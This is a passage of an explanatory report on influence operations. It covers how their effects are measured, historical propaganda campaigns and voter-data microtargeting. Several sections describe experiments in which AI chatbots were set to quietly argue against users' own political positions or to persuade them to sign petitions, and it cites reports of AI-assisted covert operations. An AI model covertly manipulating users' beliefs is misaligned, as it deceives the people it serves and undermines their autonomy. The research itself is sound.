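# Influence operations and data-driven targeting: how they work and what effect they have

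## What is an influence operation, and what would it mean for one to work?

An influence operation is an organised effort to change what a public believes or how its institutions make decisions, in which the organisers hide who they are or otherwise deceive their audience. A present-day operation might consist of a few dozen websites that look like local newspapers, several hundred social media accounts under invented names, and a small office in another country that writes for all of them. Older operations relied on forged letters, front organisations and stories slipped to friendly editors. Personal data and, more recently, artificial intelligence have changed the tools, but it is harder to establish whether they have changed the results, partly because people mean several different things when they say an operation "works".

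Researchers do not share a vocabulary for influence operations (Wanless and Pamment, 2019, *How Do You Define a Problem Like Influence?*). The definition above is close to the one in *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020), which covers efforts to influence public debate and decision-making that rely at least partly on covert activity. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS (2026), instead uses the term "foreign information manipulation and interference", and notes that most of it breaks no law. *What Makes an Influence Operation Malign?* (Yadav, Riedl and colleagues, 2023) defines influence operations much more broadly, as any organised attempt to move an audience toward a specific aim. That includes fast-food billboards and polio vaccination drives, so the task is then to separate acceptable operations from the rest. This is a reasonable way to think about ethics, but it makes the category too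 large to study as one thing.

### Concealment and coordination

In the narrower sense, an influence operation involves several people or accounts that work to a common plan and hide either the plan or who is behind it. Advertisers also coordinate, but they normally want to be identified, as does a campaign group that acts openly under its own name. Misinformation, meaning false information that people pass on in good faith, requires neither coordination nor concealment.

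Propaganda, one-sided material that serves a cause, may or may not be part of an influence operation. The Russian state channel RT broadcasts under its own name, but its reports become part of an influence operation once fake accounts like and share them to make them look popular. In Georgetown McCourt School's *Full Spectrum Propaganda Explained*, the researcher Renée DiResta describes how Russian state-linked media cited tweets as evidence when they came from journalists that Russian troll factories had invented.

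Neither test depends on whether the material is true. In 2016 Russian military intelligence stole genuine emails from the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the governing body of the US Democratic Party, and released them through an invented "hacktivist". It also doesn't matter which government is responsible. Yadav and colleagues recount that after the invasion of Iraq, the US military secretly paid Iraqi newspapers to print stories that American troops had written. That operation clearly meets both tests.

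This report uses "social engineering" in its political sense, the planned reshaping of a society's beliefs, habits or institutions. In computer security, the phrase means tricking a person into giving access. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, uses the security sense to describe fake update notices that delivered password-stealing programs.

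The best-known operators are states, especially Russia, China and Iran. Political parties and their supporters also run operations at home. Anthropic, for example, found a pro-government operator in Kenya preparing fake grassroots posts for the 2027 election. Companies run them to protect their markets, as the US fossil fuel industry did when it funded groups that appeared independent to cast doubt on climate science. Other firms run operations for hire, which Anthropic calls influence-as-a-service. One of them, the French digital advertising agency LKM Company, ran about 70 invented news sites and changed political sides depending on who was paying. Hired intermediaries make it hard to tell who ordered an operation. The EEAS attributed 29% of the 540 incidents it detected in 2025 to Russia and 6% to China.

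### From production to decision

An influence operation that works through public opinion has to succeed at several steps before it changes what an institution does. Someone has to produce content and distribute it, real people have to see it, some of them have to change their attitudes and some their behaviour, and a parliament, ministry or electorate has to decide differently as a result. Each step depends on something different (the cost of labour, a platform's rules, how much attention people have to spare, what they already believe), so success at one is no evidence of success at the next. For this reason, *IO Factory* (2026), a simulation of AI-run campaigns, records production, visibility, exposure, interpretation and attitude change separately.

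An influence operation can fail at an early stage, when real readers don't engage with what it publishes. LKM's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and more than 250 fake accounts on X commented on them, yet Anthropic saw little sign that real readers engaged with most of the articles. View counts don't prove that real people saw something, because operators can fake those too. A Turkish firm sold an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia that had a setting for how many artificial views each target should receive, and one request was for a million. Accurate figures can also mislead. News outlets reported that up to 126 million American Facebook users could have seen posts by the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg company that ran Russia's best-known troll operation, but that figure describes how widely the posts may have been distributed and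 doesn't show how many users read them.

People can also see persuasive content without being persuaded. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 Americans a chatbot to use for everyday tasks. For a randomly chosen group, the chatbot spent eight weeks quietly arguing against the user's own position on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Support for the policy moved by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, too little to distinguish from zero. Other participants had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end, which moved support by 21 points.

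Part of the reason is that 40% of the people with the stealthy chatbot never had a conversation in which it mentioned basic income. On the researchers' finer attitude scale, the stealth effect was 0.034 standard deviations across everyone assigned to that chatbot. If the whole effect came from the 60% who had at least one such conversation, it was about 0.057 among them, still only a sixth of the 0.36 from the open debate. Another reason is that a passing remark is less persuasive than a debate. The comparison also somewhat overstates the debate's advantage, because the researchers measured its effect minutes afterwards.

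A changed attitude doesn't guarantee an act, either. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models try to persuade British adults to support real petitions, and recorded both people's opinions of the petition and whether they signed it with their name and email address. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised the signing rate by 19.7 percentage points. But the versions of the AI that shifted opinion most did not produce the most signatures. Packing the conversation with information was among the best ways to change attitudes, but the worst of eight strategies for getting a signature. The correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on signing was 0.05 in one experiment and 0.18 in the other. The experiments compared only fifteen and eight conditions, respectively, so they could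 have missed a moderate correlation, though probably not a strong one.

The last link is the least clear. The release of the DNC emails led directly to the resignation of the committee's chairwoman, but the connection is usually less direct. By April 2003, after a long government campaign that included planted stories and false claims about weapons, 77% of Americans supported the invasion of Iraq. Yadav and colleagues conclude that it is hard to say whether the invasion would have happened without the campaign.

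Losses along the chain also multiply. If an operation reaches 5% of voters and changes the minds of 2% of those, it has changed the mind of one voter in a thousand. If half of those people then vote differently, it has changed one vote in two thousand, which would decide only a very close election.

An operation can also skip links in the chain. Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University tracked eleven invented stories about the extravagance of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, that a Russian campaign had planted. In the week after it appeared, each story made up about 8% of all discussion of him on X, on average. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, an interview with Jackson and Hendrix (2026), Linvill suggests that this was the aim, because a politician who mistakes the discussion for public opinion may act on it even if nobody has changed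 their mind. This is plausible, but the Clemson figure does not show that any politician did so, and a keyword count of this kind can include posts that mock a story as well as posts by people who believe it.

### How to measure an effect

A persuasive effect is the difference in attitude or behaviour between people who received a message and comparable people who did not. For example, researchers might show a video in favour of a new tax to a randomly chosen half of 2,000 people. If 42% of the viewers and 40% of the others support the tax afterwards, the average effect is 2 percentage points.

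Suppose each half contains 800 people with firm political loyalties and 200 who are undecided. Without the video, support is 40% in both groups. With it, support is 39% among the loyal and 54% among the undecided. These subgroup effects, of minus 1 and plus 14 points, are not visible in the average effect of 2 points. A campaign that could find the undecided and show the video only to them would gain far more support per viewer. This is the commercial case for data-driven targeting, which means using data about people to decide who gets a message and which message they get.

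The example also shows how easy it is to misread such numbers. With two groups of 1,000, the margin of error on the difference is about 4 points either way, so an analyst should report that the video had no detectable average effect, though it may still have had one. Among the undecided, the margin is about 10 points, so the true figure could be as low as 4 or as high as 24. An analyst who checks twenty subgroups will probably find, by luck alone, one that appears to respond strongly. But some subgroup differences are real. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had.

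The most important word in the definition is "comparable". Suppose researchers find that 70% of the people who saw an operation's posts favour some candidate, against 45% of those who did not. If the posts went to people who already followed similar accounts, most of that gap may have existed before the first post. Researchers can adjust for age, party and whatever else they have recorded, but not for differences they did not record.

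Random assignment deals with this. When chance alone decides who gets the message, the two groups are alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded, so the behaviour of the people who didn't get it can be used to estimate what the others would have done without it. Langlois-Berthelot and Janin (2026) argue in *Maps Without Destinations?* that only a difference from what would otherwise have happened should be called influence, and that views, shares and network maps only describe how content circulates. Their criticism of these measures is fair, but they would count only changes in behaviour, which seems too strict because a shift in trust can matter before anyone acts on it.

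Experiments have limits too. Covert operators do not assign their targets at random, so an experiment usually tests a technique and not the operation itself. Paid participants give the material more attention than they otherwise might. Effects can also spread between people. In a Facebook experiment on 61 million users during the 2010 US elections, part of the effect reached users through their friends, which a simple comparison of individuals would miss. Nor can an experiment show how an operation changed a parliament's decisions, because no one can rerun the same events without the operation.

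### The Breakout Scale

Investigators usually discover an operation when it is well under way, and they seldom know what the operators wanted. They cannot wait for an experiment to measure its effect. The Breakout Scale, which Nimmo designed for them in 2020, ranks an operation by how far its material has spread beyond the place where the operators planted it.

| Category | How far the material has spread | Example |
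|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | A Polish Twitter campaign in 2017 that produced 15,000 tweets in minutes and was dead within hours |
| Two | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms with no spread beyond the operation's own circle | "Spamouflage Dragon", a pro-Chinese network whose accounts reacted only to one another |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory before the press took it up |
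| Four | Mainstream media | Two Russian troll accounts that the *Los Angeles Times* quoted as ordinary Americans |
| Five | Celebrities or leading politicians who repeat the message | The musician Roger Waters calling Syria's White Helmets rescue group fake |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | The theft and release of the DNC emails |

The scale is quick to use, and two investigators with the same evidence should arrive at roughly the same rating. LKM's network was a Category Two despite its thousands of articles. But the ratings are ranks, not quantities, and Nimmo is clear that they approximate potential impact. They don't measure how many people saw the material or whether it changed any minds, and hostile press coverage can raise an operation's rating just as friendly coverage can.

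In May 2016 the Internet Research Agency organised two opposing rallies on the same day in Houston, Texas, and encouraged people to bring guns. That made the operation a Category Six. Fewer than a dozen people came to one rally and about 60 to the other, and nobody was hurt.

The opposite error is also possible. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations that try to go viral, but fits badly where operators build relationships, join communities or work through private conversations with an AI. A chatbot that changed a thousand people's minds in separate conversations would rate no higher than the Polish tweets if nobody reposted what it said.

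### Two views of the evidence

Some people hold that data and AI give a few actors a new kind of power over many. They argue that an operator can now keep a file on every person who matters, write to each one separately, watch the response and adjust, all at a price a small office can afford. Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that built voter profiles from Facebook data, made the idea famous. A more recent example is GoLaxy, a Chinese company whose internal files covered 117 members of the US Congress and whose accounts, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026), "listened, learned, and persuaded". The files can show whom the company was targeting, but not whether it persuaded them. Experiments support the view better, because a few minutes with an AI moved opinions and signatures by around 20 points. An operator who achieved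 a tenth of that among the right voters would not need to persuade anyone else.

The opposing view is that people are hard to persuade and that technology mostly produces more content that nobody reads. Langlois-Berthelot and Janin cite a 2018 analysis of 49 field experiments by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, which estimated that the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on candidate choice in US general elections was close to zero. Bateman and Jackson (2024), in *Countering Disinformation*, add that AI can make falsehoods more realistic and more personal, but that these qualities are not necessarily what makes people believe them. Anthropic reports that most of the covert content it found drew little or no genuine engagement. This finding is limited because the company catches operations while they are still being built and cannot count the ones it missed.

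Studies of real online influence have reached different conclusions. *Foreign influencer operations* (2026) cites one that found no discernible effect from Russian accounts on Twitter in 2016, and a randomised field experiment in which TikTok influencers substantially shifted political attitudes. The Carnegie Endowment's *Measuring the Effects of Influence Operations* (2021) reviewed 82 studies and described the research as "limited and scattered". *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) still treats the effect on public opinion as an open question, while granting that AI increases the quantity and quality of what operators produce.

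Much of the disagreement is over how often an operator can hold the attention of people who never asked for an argument. Both sides can accept that an AI persuades well once someone chooses to argue with it, and that thousands of articles persuade nobody if they go unread.

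## How were opinion and institutions influenced before the internet, and with what measured effect?

Before the internet, governments and companies ran influence campaigns through newspapers, public speakers, scientific committees and radio stations. Four of the best-documented cases are an American wartime propaganda agency, a banana company's press campaign against the government of Guatemala, a Soviet rumour about AIDS, and the tobacco industry's defence of cigarettes. Archives show in detail what the organisers did but seldom what effect it had, because nobody at the time kept a comparison group. For radio, economists constructed comparison groups decades later, and their estimates give a better idea of how much effect mass propaganda can have.

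### Four campaigns and their archives

In April 1917, a week after the United States entered the First World War, President Woodrow Wilson set up the Committee on Public Information (CPI) under the journalist George Creel to build support for the war, especially for conscription and war bond sales. The CPI constantly sent newspapers ready-made articles, printed tens of millions of pamphlets and recruited the "Four Minute Men", volunteers who gave short speeches in cinemas while the projectionist changed reels. Most of this was propaganda under the government's name, but the CPI also secretly paid for the American Alliance for Labor and Democracy, a pro-war group that posed as an independent movement of trade unionists. In 1918 it published documents that portrayed Lenin as a German agent, which the historian George Kennan showed in 1956 to be forgeries.

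By Creel's own count, 75,000 Four Minute Men gave 755,190 speeches to a combined audience of 314 million, about three times the country's population. These figures measure output and, loosely, reach. Nearly ten million men did register for the draft on one day in June 1917, and Americans lent the government more than $20 billion. But men could go to prison for failing to register, and people could be imprisoned under the Espionage and Sedition Acts for speaking against the war. National opinion polls did not begin until the 1930s, so there is no way to tell how much of the support came from the CPI. Its reputation owes a good deal to people who had worked for it. One of them, Edward Bernays, wrote in *Propaganda* (1928) that the war had revealed how far the public mind could be organised, a service he was by then selling to companies.

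One of his later clients was the United Fruit Company, an American banana grower that owned more land in Guatemala than anyone else. In 1952 Guatemala's president, Jacobo Árbenz, began a land reform. His government took several hundred thousand acres the company was not farming and offered to pay the low value the company had declared for tax. Bernays aimed his campaign at a small number of American editors and reporters, and through them at Washington. His papers, now in the Library of Congress, include material about communism in Guatemala that he gave to the journalists and plans for press tours paid for by the company. Leading newspapers then published alarming coverage. In June 1954 a small force armed and trained by the CIA invaded the country, and Árbenz resigned nine days later.

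The claim that the press campaign caused the coup is an inference, supported by the order of events and by United Fruit's friends in the Eisenhower administration. But officials had their own fears about communism, and the administration sued United Fruit under antitrust law within a week of Árbenz's fall, which would be odd if it had been acting mainly for the company. José Manuel Fortuny, who led the Guatemalan communists, later told the historian Piero Gleijeses that the Americans would have overthrown them even if Guatemala had grown no bananas. Bernays probably made the intervention easier to defend to the American public.

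The CIA ran a separate influence operation inside Guatemala. Broadcasters on its radio station, the Voice of Liberation, pretended to be in a rebel camp in the country and exaggerated the size of the invasion. Guatemalan officers refused to fight, but they also expected American troops to invade if they defeated the rebels, so it is unclear how much the broadcasts contributed to their refusal.

The Soviet campaign about AIDS began in July 1983, when *Patriot*, an Indian newspaper with Soviet links, printed an anonymous letter, supposedly from an American scientist, claiming that the Pentagon had created the disease in weapons research. Almost nobody took up the claim until the KGB, the Soviet security service, revived it two years later. In a September 1985 telegram, now in the Bulgarian archives, the KGB told its Bulgarian colleagues that it wanted people abroad to blame AIDS on secret American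 experiments. A Soviet weekly repeated the story, citing *Patriot*, and Jakob Segal, an East German biophysicist, supplied a scientific-looking argument that the virus came from an army laboratory in Maryland. By 1987 media in more than 80 countries had carried the story. In 1992 Yevgeny Primakov, then head of Russian foreign intelligence, admitted his service's role.

The campaign would be at least a Category Four on the Breakout Scale, but its effect on belief is harder to establish. Laura Bogart and Sheryl Thorburn surveyed 500 African Americans for a paper published in 2005, and more than a quarter said that AIDS came from a government laboratory. But Black Americans had other reasons to be suspicious. Between 1932 and 1972, the US Public Health Service deliberately left several hundred Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, untreated for syphilis. Rumours about a man-made virus had also circulated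 in the United States before the KGB's campaign took off. We can tell from the survey how common the belief was, but not how much of it was due to the Soviet campaign.

The tobacco companies had an easier goal, since they only needed people to remain unsure whether smoking caused cancer. In December 1953, after researchers had produced tumours in mice by painting them with cigarette tar, the heads of the largest American tobacco companies met in New York and hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. The next month they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, promising to fund independent research. The committee they created paid real scientists, often to study causes of cancer other than smoking, and supplied journalists with experts who would say the question was open. The companies later made the same argument to Congress and juries.

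Lawsuits have since forced the companies to release millions of internal documents. In one, from 1969, an executive at Brown & Williamson wrote that "doubt is our product". In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public. There is therefore little dispute about what they did or why, but the effect is harder to measure. Only 44% of Americans told Gallup in 1958 that smoking caused cancer, compared with 78% in 1968, four years after the Surgeon General's report on smoking. The 1958 figure may have been low because the doubt campaign worked, but also because medical news travels slowly and smokers, then more than 40% of American adults, did not want to believe it. The companies probably delayed both public acceptance and regulation, but they campaigned in the whole country at once, so there is no unaffected region to compare with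 to estimate how long the delay was.

### Uneven radio reception as a natural experiment

Radio signals often fail to reach some places. If two villages are equally far from a transmitter and similar in wealth, religion and politics, but a ridge blocks the signal to one of them, that village shows roughly what would have happened in the other without the broadcasts. Researchers call this a natural experiment because exposure depends on circumstances that are almost as random as a coin toss. Engineering software can predict signal strength from a transmitter's position and power and the shape of the land, so economists can estimate past reception in places where nobody recorded it.

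The method depends on reception being unrelated to anything else that affects the outcome. Broadcasters put their transmitters where many people live, and city dwellers vote differently from farmers, so simply comparing places with strong and weak signals would mislead. Researchers therefore adjust for population, distance and altitude. They also run placebo tests, looking for an effect where there should be none, such as on an election held before the station carried any politics.

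*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) applied the method to more than 900 German districts and five parliamentary elections. Until 1929, German radio carried concerts, lectures and almost no politics. From 1929 to 1932 it supported the democratic government and gave the Nazis almost no airtime. The Nazis took it over after Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933. Hitler had never been allowed on the radio before, but he spoke on it 16 times in the five weeks before the March election.

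Radio reduced the Nazi vote when broadcasts opposed the party and increased it when they supported the party. In September 1930 the Nazis won 18.2% of the vote, and Adena and colleagues estimate that they would have won 22.3% without radio. In March 1933 they won 43.9%, against an estimated 41.0% without it. Their share had risen by almost 11 points since the previous November, so by this estimate radio accounts for about a quarter of the gain. During the 1933 campaign the Nazis also arrested communist leaders and attacked their opponents' meetings.

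Germany is not ideal for this design because much of it is flat, so reception depended largely on distance from transmitters, most of which stood in or near big cities. But reception had no relation to the Nazi vote in 1928, when radio was still apolitical. It is also hard to think of a hidden difference between districts that would have held the Nazis back in 1930 and helped them in 1933, just as the broadcasts switched from anti-Nazi to pro-Nazi.

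The study is also a clear example of effects that differ in direction between subgroups. For the later 1930s, Adena and colleagues looked at deportations of Jews, which then often began with a neighbour's denunciation, and at antisemitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*. On average, better reception meant more of both. The effect was strongest in towns where mobs had attacked Jews during the Black Death, about six centuries earlier. In towns that had a Jewish community during the Black Death but no such attack, better reception meant fewer deportations and letters. This reversal suggests that the broadcasts changed minds, in some places against the Nazis, because merely letting people know that the state would not punish them should not have reduced hostility anywhere.

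### Radio in the Rwandan genocide

In April 1994, after someone shot down the Rwandan president's plane, extremists from the Hutu majority seized the government and organised the killing of at least 500,000 people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a popular station that the extremists' allies had founded the year before, called Tutsi cockroaches and urged listeners to kill them. Rwanda's hills were a major obstacle to the station's signal.

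Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, compared 1,065 villages to estimate how much the radio station RTLM increased participation in the Rwandan genocide, measured by the number of people later prosecuted in local courts. The study compared villages within the same commune and adjusted for altitude and distance from the transmitter, so most of the remaining variation in reception came from hills between the transmitter and the village. Full coverage raised prosecutions by 62–69% compared with none. The average village had a signal over only about a fifth of its area, so the national effect was smaller. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 participants, or 10% of the total, to RTLM.

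Among militia members, the share was 29%. Most of this came from villages within about 10 kilometres of those with reception, which suggests that listeners recruited their neighbours. As a placebo test, Yanagizawa-Drott also mapped reception of Radio Rwanda, the older and much less extreme state station. It had no detectable effect on violence.

People who studied the genocide through interviews had come to think that radio mattered less than its reputation suggests. Straus's *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects* describes a survey of 210 convicted perpetrators in 15 prisons. None named radio as the main reason they took part, and when asked directly whether radio had led them to take part, about 85% of the 176 who answered said no. Most said that an official or a group of violent men had recruited them in person. Straus also argues that most of the killing was over before RTLM's worst broadcasts,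 but this argument is weak because only four of the surviving transcripts are known to come from the month with most of the killing.

The interviews and the statistics conflict less than they seem to. Even with a national effect of 10%, the great majority could truthfully say that radio did not move them. And if a militia leader heard the broadcast and then recruited people door to door, they would remember his visit rather than the broadcast. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II*, a comment on an early version of the statistical study, points out that an estimate of the broadcasts' average effect can't refute Straus's main claim, which was that they mattered only in a setting that was already violent.

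Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, criticizes Yanagizawa-Drott's data, which covered where people could have heard RTLM but not who listened. The two may differ a lot. About 34% of households owned a radio, but only about 20% of the population had a signal at home by the study's measure. In Zambia and Kenya people took portable radios to work in the fields, and Danning suggests that Rwandans may have done the same, or gathered where reception was good. One militia member spent his mornings listening to the radio on the roof of his shop, then came down and told everyone the news. When Danning removed reception from the statistical model, it predicted participation in new villages just as well. Danning also cites a 2017 analysis by Hollie Nyseth Brehm, which compared whole communes and found no link between RTLM coverage and killing.

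Random errors in the reception map would make the study underestimate RTLM's effect, so bad data could explain the finding only if the errors followed some pattern connected with violence. A real cause also doesn't always improve a forecast, especially when it accounts for a tenth of the outcome. The commune result is a stronger objection, because if most of the militia effect came from recruiting in nearby villages, a comparison of communes should pick up some of it. RTLM probably did increase the violence, mainly through the militias, but the 10% figure is far less certain than it sounds.

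### The persuasion rate

A change of 4 percentage points in a vote and a 60% rise in prosecutions are not comparable numbers. To put such results on one scale, DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, use the persuasion rate, which estimates how many people a message convinced out of those who received it and did not already agree:

persuasion rate = 100 × (yT − yC) / [(eT − eC) × (1 − y0)]

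Here yT and yC are the shares of the treatment and control groups who do what the message asks, eT and eC are the shares who received the message, and y0 is the share who would have done what it asks anyway. In a 1998 experiment in New Haven, Connecticut, canvassers went door to door asking people to vote. Turnout was 47.2% among the people they tried to visit and 44.8% among the rest, a difference of 2.4 points. But the canvassers spoke to only 27.9% of the people they tried to visit, and about 45% of people would have voted anyway. The persuasion rate is therefore 0.024 / (0.279 × 0.552), or 15.6%.

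The table shows some other rates. Those for vote shares come from more complicated versions of the formula.

| Message | What it led people to do | Persuasion rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| German radio before the 1930 election | Not vote for extremist parties | 36.8% | Adena and colleagues |
| Nazi radio before the March 1933 election | Vote Nazi | 9.8% | Adena and colleagues |
| Fox News on US cable television, 1996–2000 | Vote Republican | 11.6% | DellaVigna and Gentzkow |
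| Free subscription to *The Washington Post*, 2005 | Support the Democrat for governor of Virginia | 19.5% | DellaVigna and Gentzkow |
| Endorsement of Al Gore in *The New York Times*, 2000 | Support Gore | 2.0% | DellaVigna and Gentzkow |
| NTV, an independent Russian television channel, 1999 | Vote for opposition parties | 7.7% | DellaVigna and Gentzkow |
| The same channel and election | Not vote for the government party | 65% | Adena and colleagues |

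The two NTV figures show how easily the measure can mislead. For the same channel and election, the rate is 7.7% for persuading people to vote for a party and 65% for persuading them not to. Part of the reason is that it is easier to put people off a party than to win them for another, since they can stay at home. The rest of the gap comes from how the rate is calculated. A message against a party can only work on people who would otherwise have voted for it, and when this group is small, a modest number of lost votes is a large fraction of it.

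In Germany, too, most of the gap between the two persuasion rates in the table comes from the size of the groups, so democratic radio was not necessarily almost four times as persuasive as Nazi radio. Democratic radio reduced the Nazi vote by 4.1 points in 1930, which was 18% of the party's potential voters. Nazi radio raised it by 2.9 points in 1933, which was only 5% of the much larger group who would not otherwise have voted for the party. Adena and colleagues add that the 1933 campaign was shorter and aimed mainly at poor workers, few of whom owned a radio.

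According to DellaVigna and Gentzkow, the rate varies with the message, the source and what the audience already believes. They also cite reviews of advertising experiments in which a large share of advertisements had no detectable effect. In the 1960s the brewer Anheuser-Busch found that its sales rose both where it advertised more and where it advertised less, and cut its advertising in most markets.

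A high persuasion rate can also produce a small total effect. Fox News convinced 11.6% of the viewers who were open to persuasion, but its arrival on local cable raised the Republican vote share by only about 0.4 points, because few additional people watched it. All the media in the table were regular outlets that their audiences knew, so this research measures very little of what a covert operator could achieve with an unknown website.

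### Do the same conditions exist online?

In the German and Rwandan cases, one side controlled the channel. In 1930 German democrats could keep the Nazis off the radio, and in 1933 the Nazis could do the same to them. One of Rwanda's two national stations broadcast for the people organising the killing. Such control isn't essential, since NTV and *The Washington Post* influenced voters who had other outlets, but it keeps opponents from answering. A foreign operator on Facebook or X lacks it, because the platform's owner can delete the operator's accounts and every post competes with thousands of others. Governments that block foreign sites and run the main broadcasters, as Russia's does, come much closer to such control, but only at home.

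A private conversation with a chatbot is another partial exception, because no rival speaker is present. But Velez and colleagues found with their stealthy chatbot that this is of little use if the subject hardly comes up.

Propaganda also worked better when its audience had few other sources. In Rwanda, Yanagizawa-Drott found that RTLM's effect was about half as large where schooling was somewhat more common, perhaps because people who could read had access to less extreme newspapers, though schooling may have mattered in other ways too. Contrary information is usually easy to find on the internet, which should make an operator's task harder. But people have to look for it, and the AIDS story spread to dozens of countries while American officials were publicly denying it. An operation is probably more dangerous in a small language with two or three news sites than in English.

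Several of the old campaigns were also backed by force. RTLM made it clear that the new government would not punish killers, and that Hutu who refused to take part would count as enemies. The militias and the army killed thousands of Hutu who opposed them, so listeners had reason to obey whether or not they believed the broadcasts. A troll farm in another country can't make that kind of threat, although a government that runs fake accounts against its own citizens can.

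The remaining condition, an audience already inclined to agree, is easier to meet online than it was on the radio. The Nazis had to broadcast the same programme to towns where it helped them and towns where it hurt them. If an operator can tell sympathetic people from hostile ones, they can avoid the backlash by leaving the hostile ones out. But sympathetic people already agree with much of the message, so the operator has more to gain by prompting them to act than by persuading them further. RTLM did this with the militias, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that most of the extra signatures on petitions came from people who already supported the cause.

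## How is personal data used to choose whom to target?

Microtargeting uses data to direct messages at small groups or single people, usually by several traits at once. For example, an advertiser on Facebook can show a message only to nurses over fifty in one county. In the United States, microtargeting grew out of door-to-door canvassing, according to *Online Political Microtargeting* (2025). Before Facebook existed, strategists were buying customer records from car dealers and loyalty schemes to learn which brands each party's voters preferred.

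A campaign wants to know whether to spend money targeting Carol Jensen, a fictional 52-year-old nurse in Michigan.

### From the electoral roll to a profile

Carol's record starts when she registers to vote and the state notes her name and address. The state later notes whether she voted, but not whom she voted for, because the ballot is secret. A federal law of 2002 required each state to keep a single computerised list of voters, and private companies combine these lists into national "voter files". *Privacy Violations in Election Results* (2023) describes a file from the vendor L2 that contains each voter's name, date of birth and address, the elections they voted in and the voting method they used.

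The vendor then adds data from credit bureaus and consumer data companies, such as estimates of Carol's income, education and religion. Michigan doesn't register voters by party, so the vendor has to predict Carol's. TargetSmart's *Understanding modeled data* describes the usual method. The company surveys some voters about their politics, looks for patterns that link their answers to the data in their files, and applies those patterns to everyone else. Vendors can predict views on abortion or gun control the same way.

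In *Commercial Voter Files and the Study of U.S. Politics*, Igielnik, Keeter and colleagues (2018) tested the accuracy of commercial voter files. They asked five vendors to find nearly 4,000 members of a Pew Research Center survey panel, then compared the files with the panellists' own answers. On average, the files had the right race or ethnicity for 79% of the people the vendors found, the right education for 51% and the right income for 37%, counting missing entries as errors. The party prediction was right for 67%.

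The vendors were better at predicting who would vote. Past voting is a good guide to future voting, and the vendors have official records of who voted in earlier elections. When Igielnik and colleagues used the vendors' turnout scores to adjust their 2016 poll, Hillary Clinton's lead fell from 7 points to between 3 and 5, closer to the 2 points by which she won the popular vote.

The five vendors' files also missed many people. The best vendor found 79% of the panel and the worst found 50%. Only 14% of panel members who had moved in the past year were in all five files. Carol is easy to find because she has lived in the same house for ten years. Young people and frequent movers are harder to target, however good the models are.

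### Predicting a view and predicting a change

Campaigns usually give each voter two scores, one for how likely they are to support the candidate and one for how likely they are to vote. According to *Influencing elections with statistics* (2013), campaigns use these scores to choose whom to mobilise (probable supporters who may not vote) and whom to persuade (probable voters who don't support the candidate).

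The second choice depends on an assumption that the scores can't test. If Carol has a 30% chance of supporting the candidate, she may be wavering, or she may be one of many people with similar records who mostly made up their minds years ago. The score is a prediction of what she thinks now. The campaign needs to know whether its leaflet would change that, which is what uplift modelling tries to estimate:

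uplift(x) = P(support | leaflet, x) − P(support | no leaflet, x)

Here x is everything the campaign knows about a voter, and each P is the probability that a voter with those characteristics supports the candidate. Carol either gets the leaflet or doesn't, so nobody can observe her uplift. Instead, the campaign runs a randomised experiment on a large sample and looks for the kinds of people who respond most.

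Suppose it finds three groups:

| Group | Support without leaflet | Support with leaflet | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older nurses and teachers | 30% | 36% | +6 points |
| Suburban parents | 50% | 47% | −3 points |
| Retired union members | 65% | 65% | 0 |

A campaign that had only support scores might send the leaflet to the suburban parents, because they are evenly divided and look persuadable. Doing so would lose votes, while the nurses respond best to the leaflet even though their scores make them look less promising.

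Uplift is much harder to estimate than support. A few thousand interviews are enough for a useful model of party preference. A campaign needs about 20,000 people in its experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting that one half of the electorate responds 4 points more strongly than the other. If the true difference is 2 points, it needs about 80,000. Large campaigns can sometimes afford this, and Barack Obama's in 2008 tried to predict how individual voters would respond to different conversation scripts. A covert operator can rarely survey its targets. It can see who clicked on or shared a post, but people often click on things they already agree with.

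### From a list of names to an audience

To reach specific voters on Facebook, a campaign uploads a list of their names, email addresses and phone numbers. Facebook looks for matching accounts and lets the campaign advertise to them as a "custom audience". The campaign can also ask for a "lookalike audience" of other users who resemble the people on its list, though Facebook doesn't publish how it defines resemblance. *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (Sapiezynski, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) cites tests in which lookalike audiences had much the same demographic and political slant as the original lists. A list of supporters will therefore mostly yield more people who already agree with the campaign. To find people it could persuade, the campaign would need to start with a list of people whose minds it has already changed.

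Some advertisers pay an outside company to link voter records to phones. In *Match Rate Is Not Match Quality*, Konitzer and Rothschild (2026) examined links that two such companies, LiveRamp and Kochava, supplied in 2019 and 2020 to a polling firm with which both researchers were associated. LiveRamp returned phone identifiers for 65% of the voters. The phones' users had also answered surveys, so Konitzer and Rothschild could compare the users' age bracket and gender with the voter record. Age bracket and gender both matched in only 21.8% of LiveRamp's links, and in 23.6% of those that Kochava labelled as matches to an individual.

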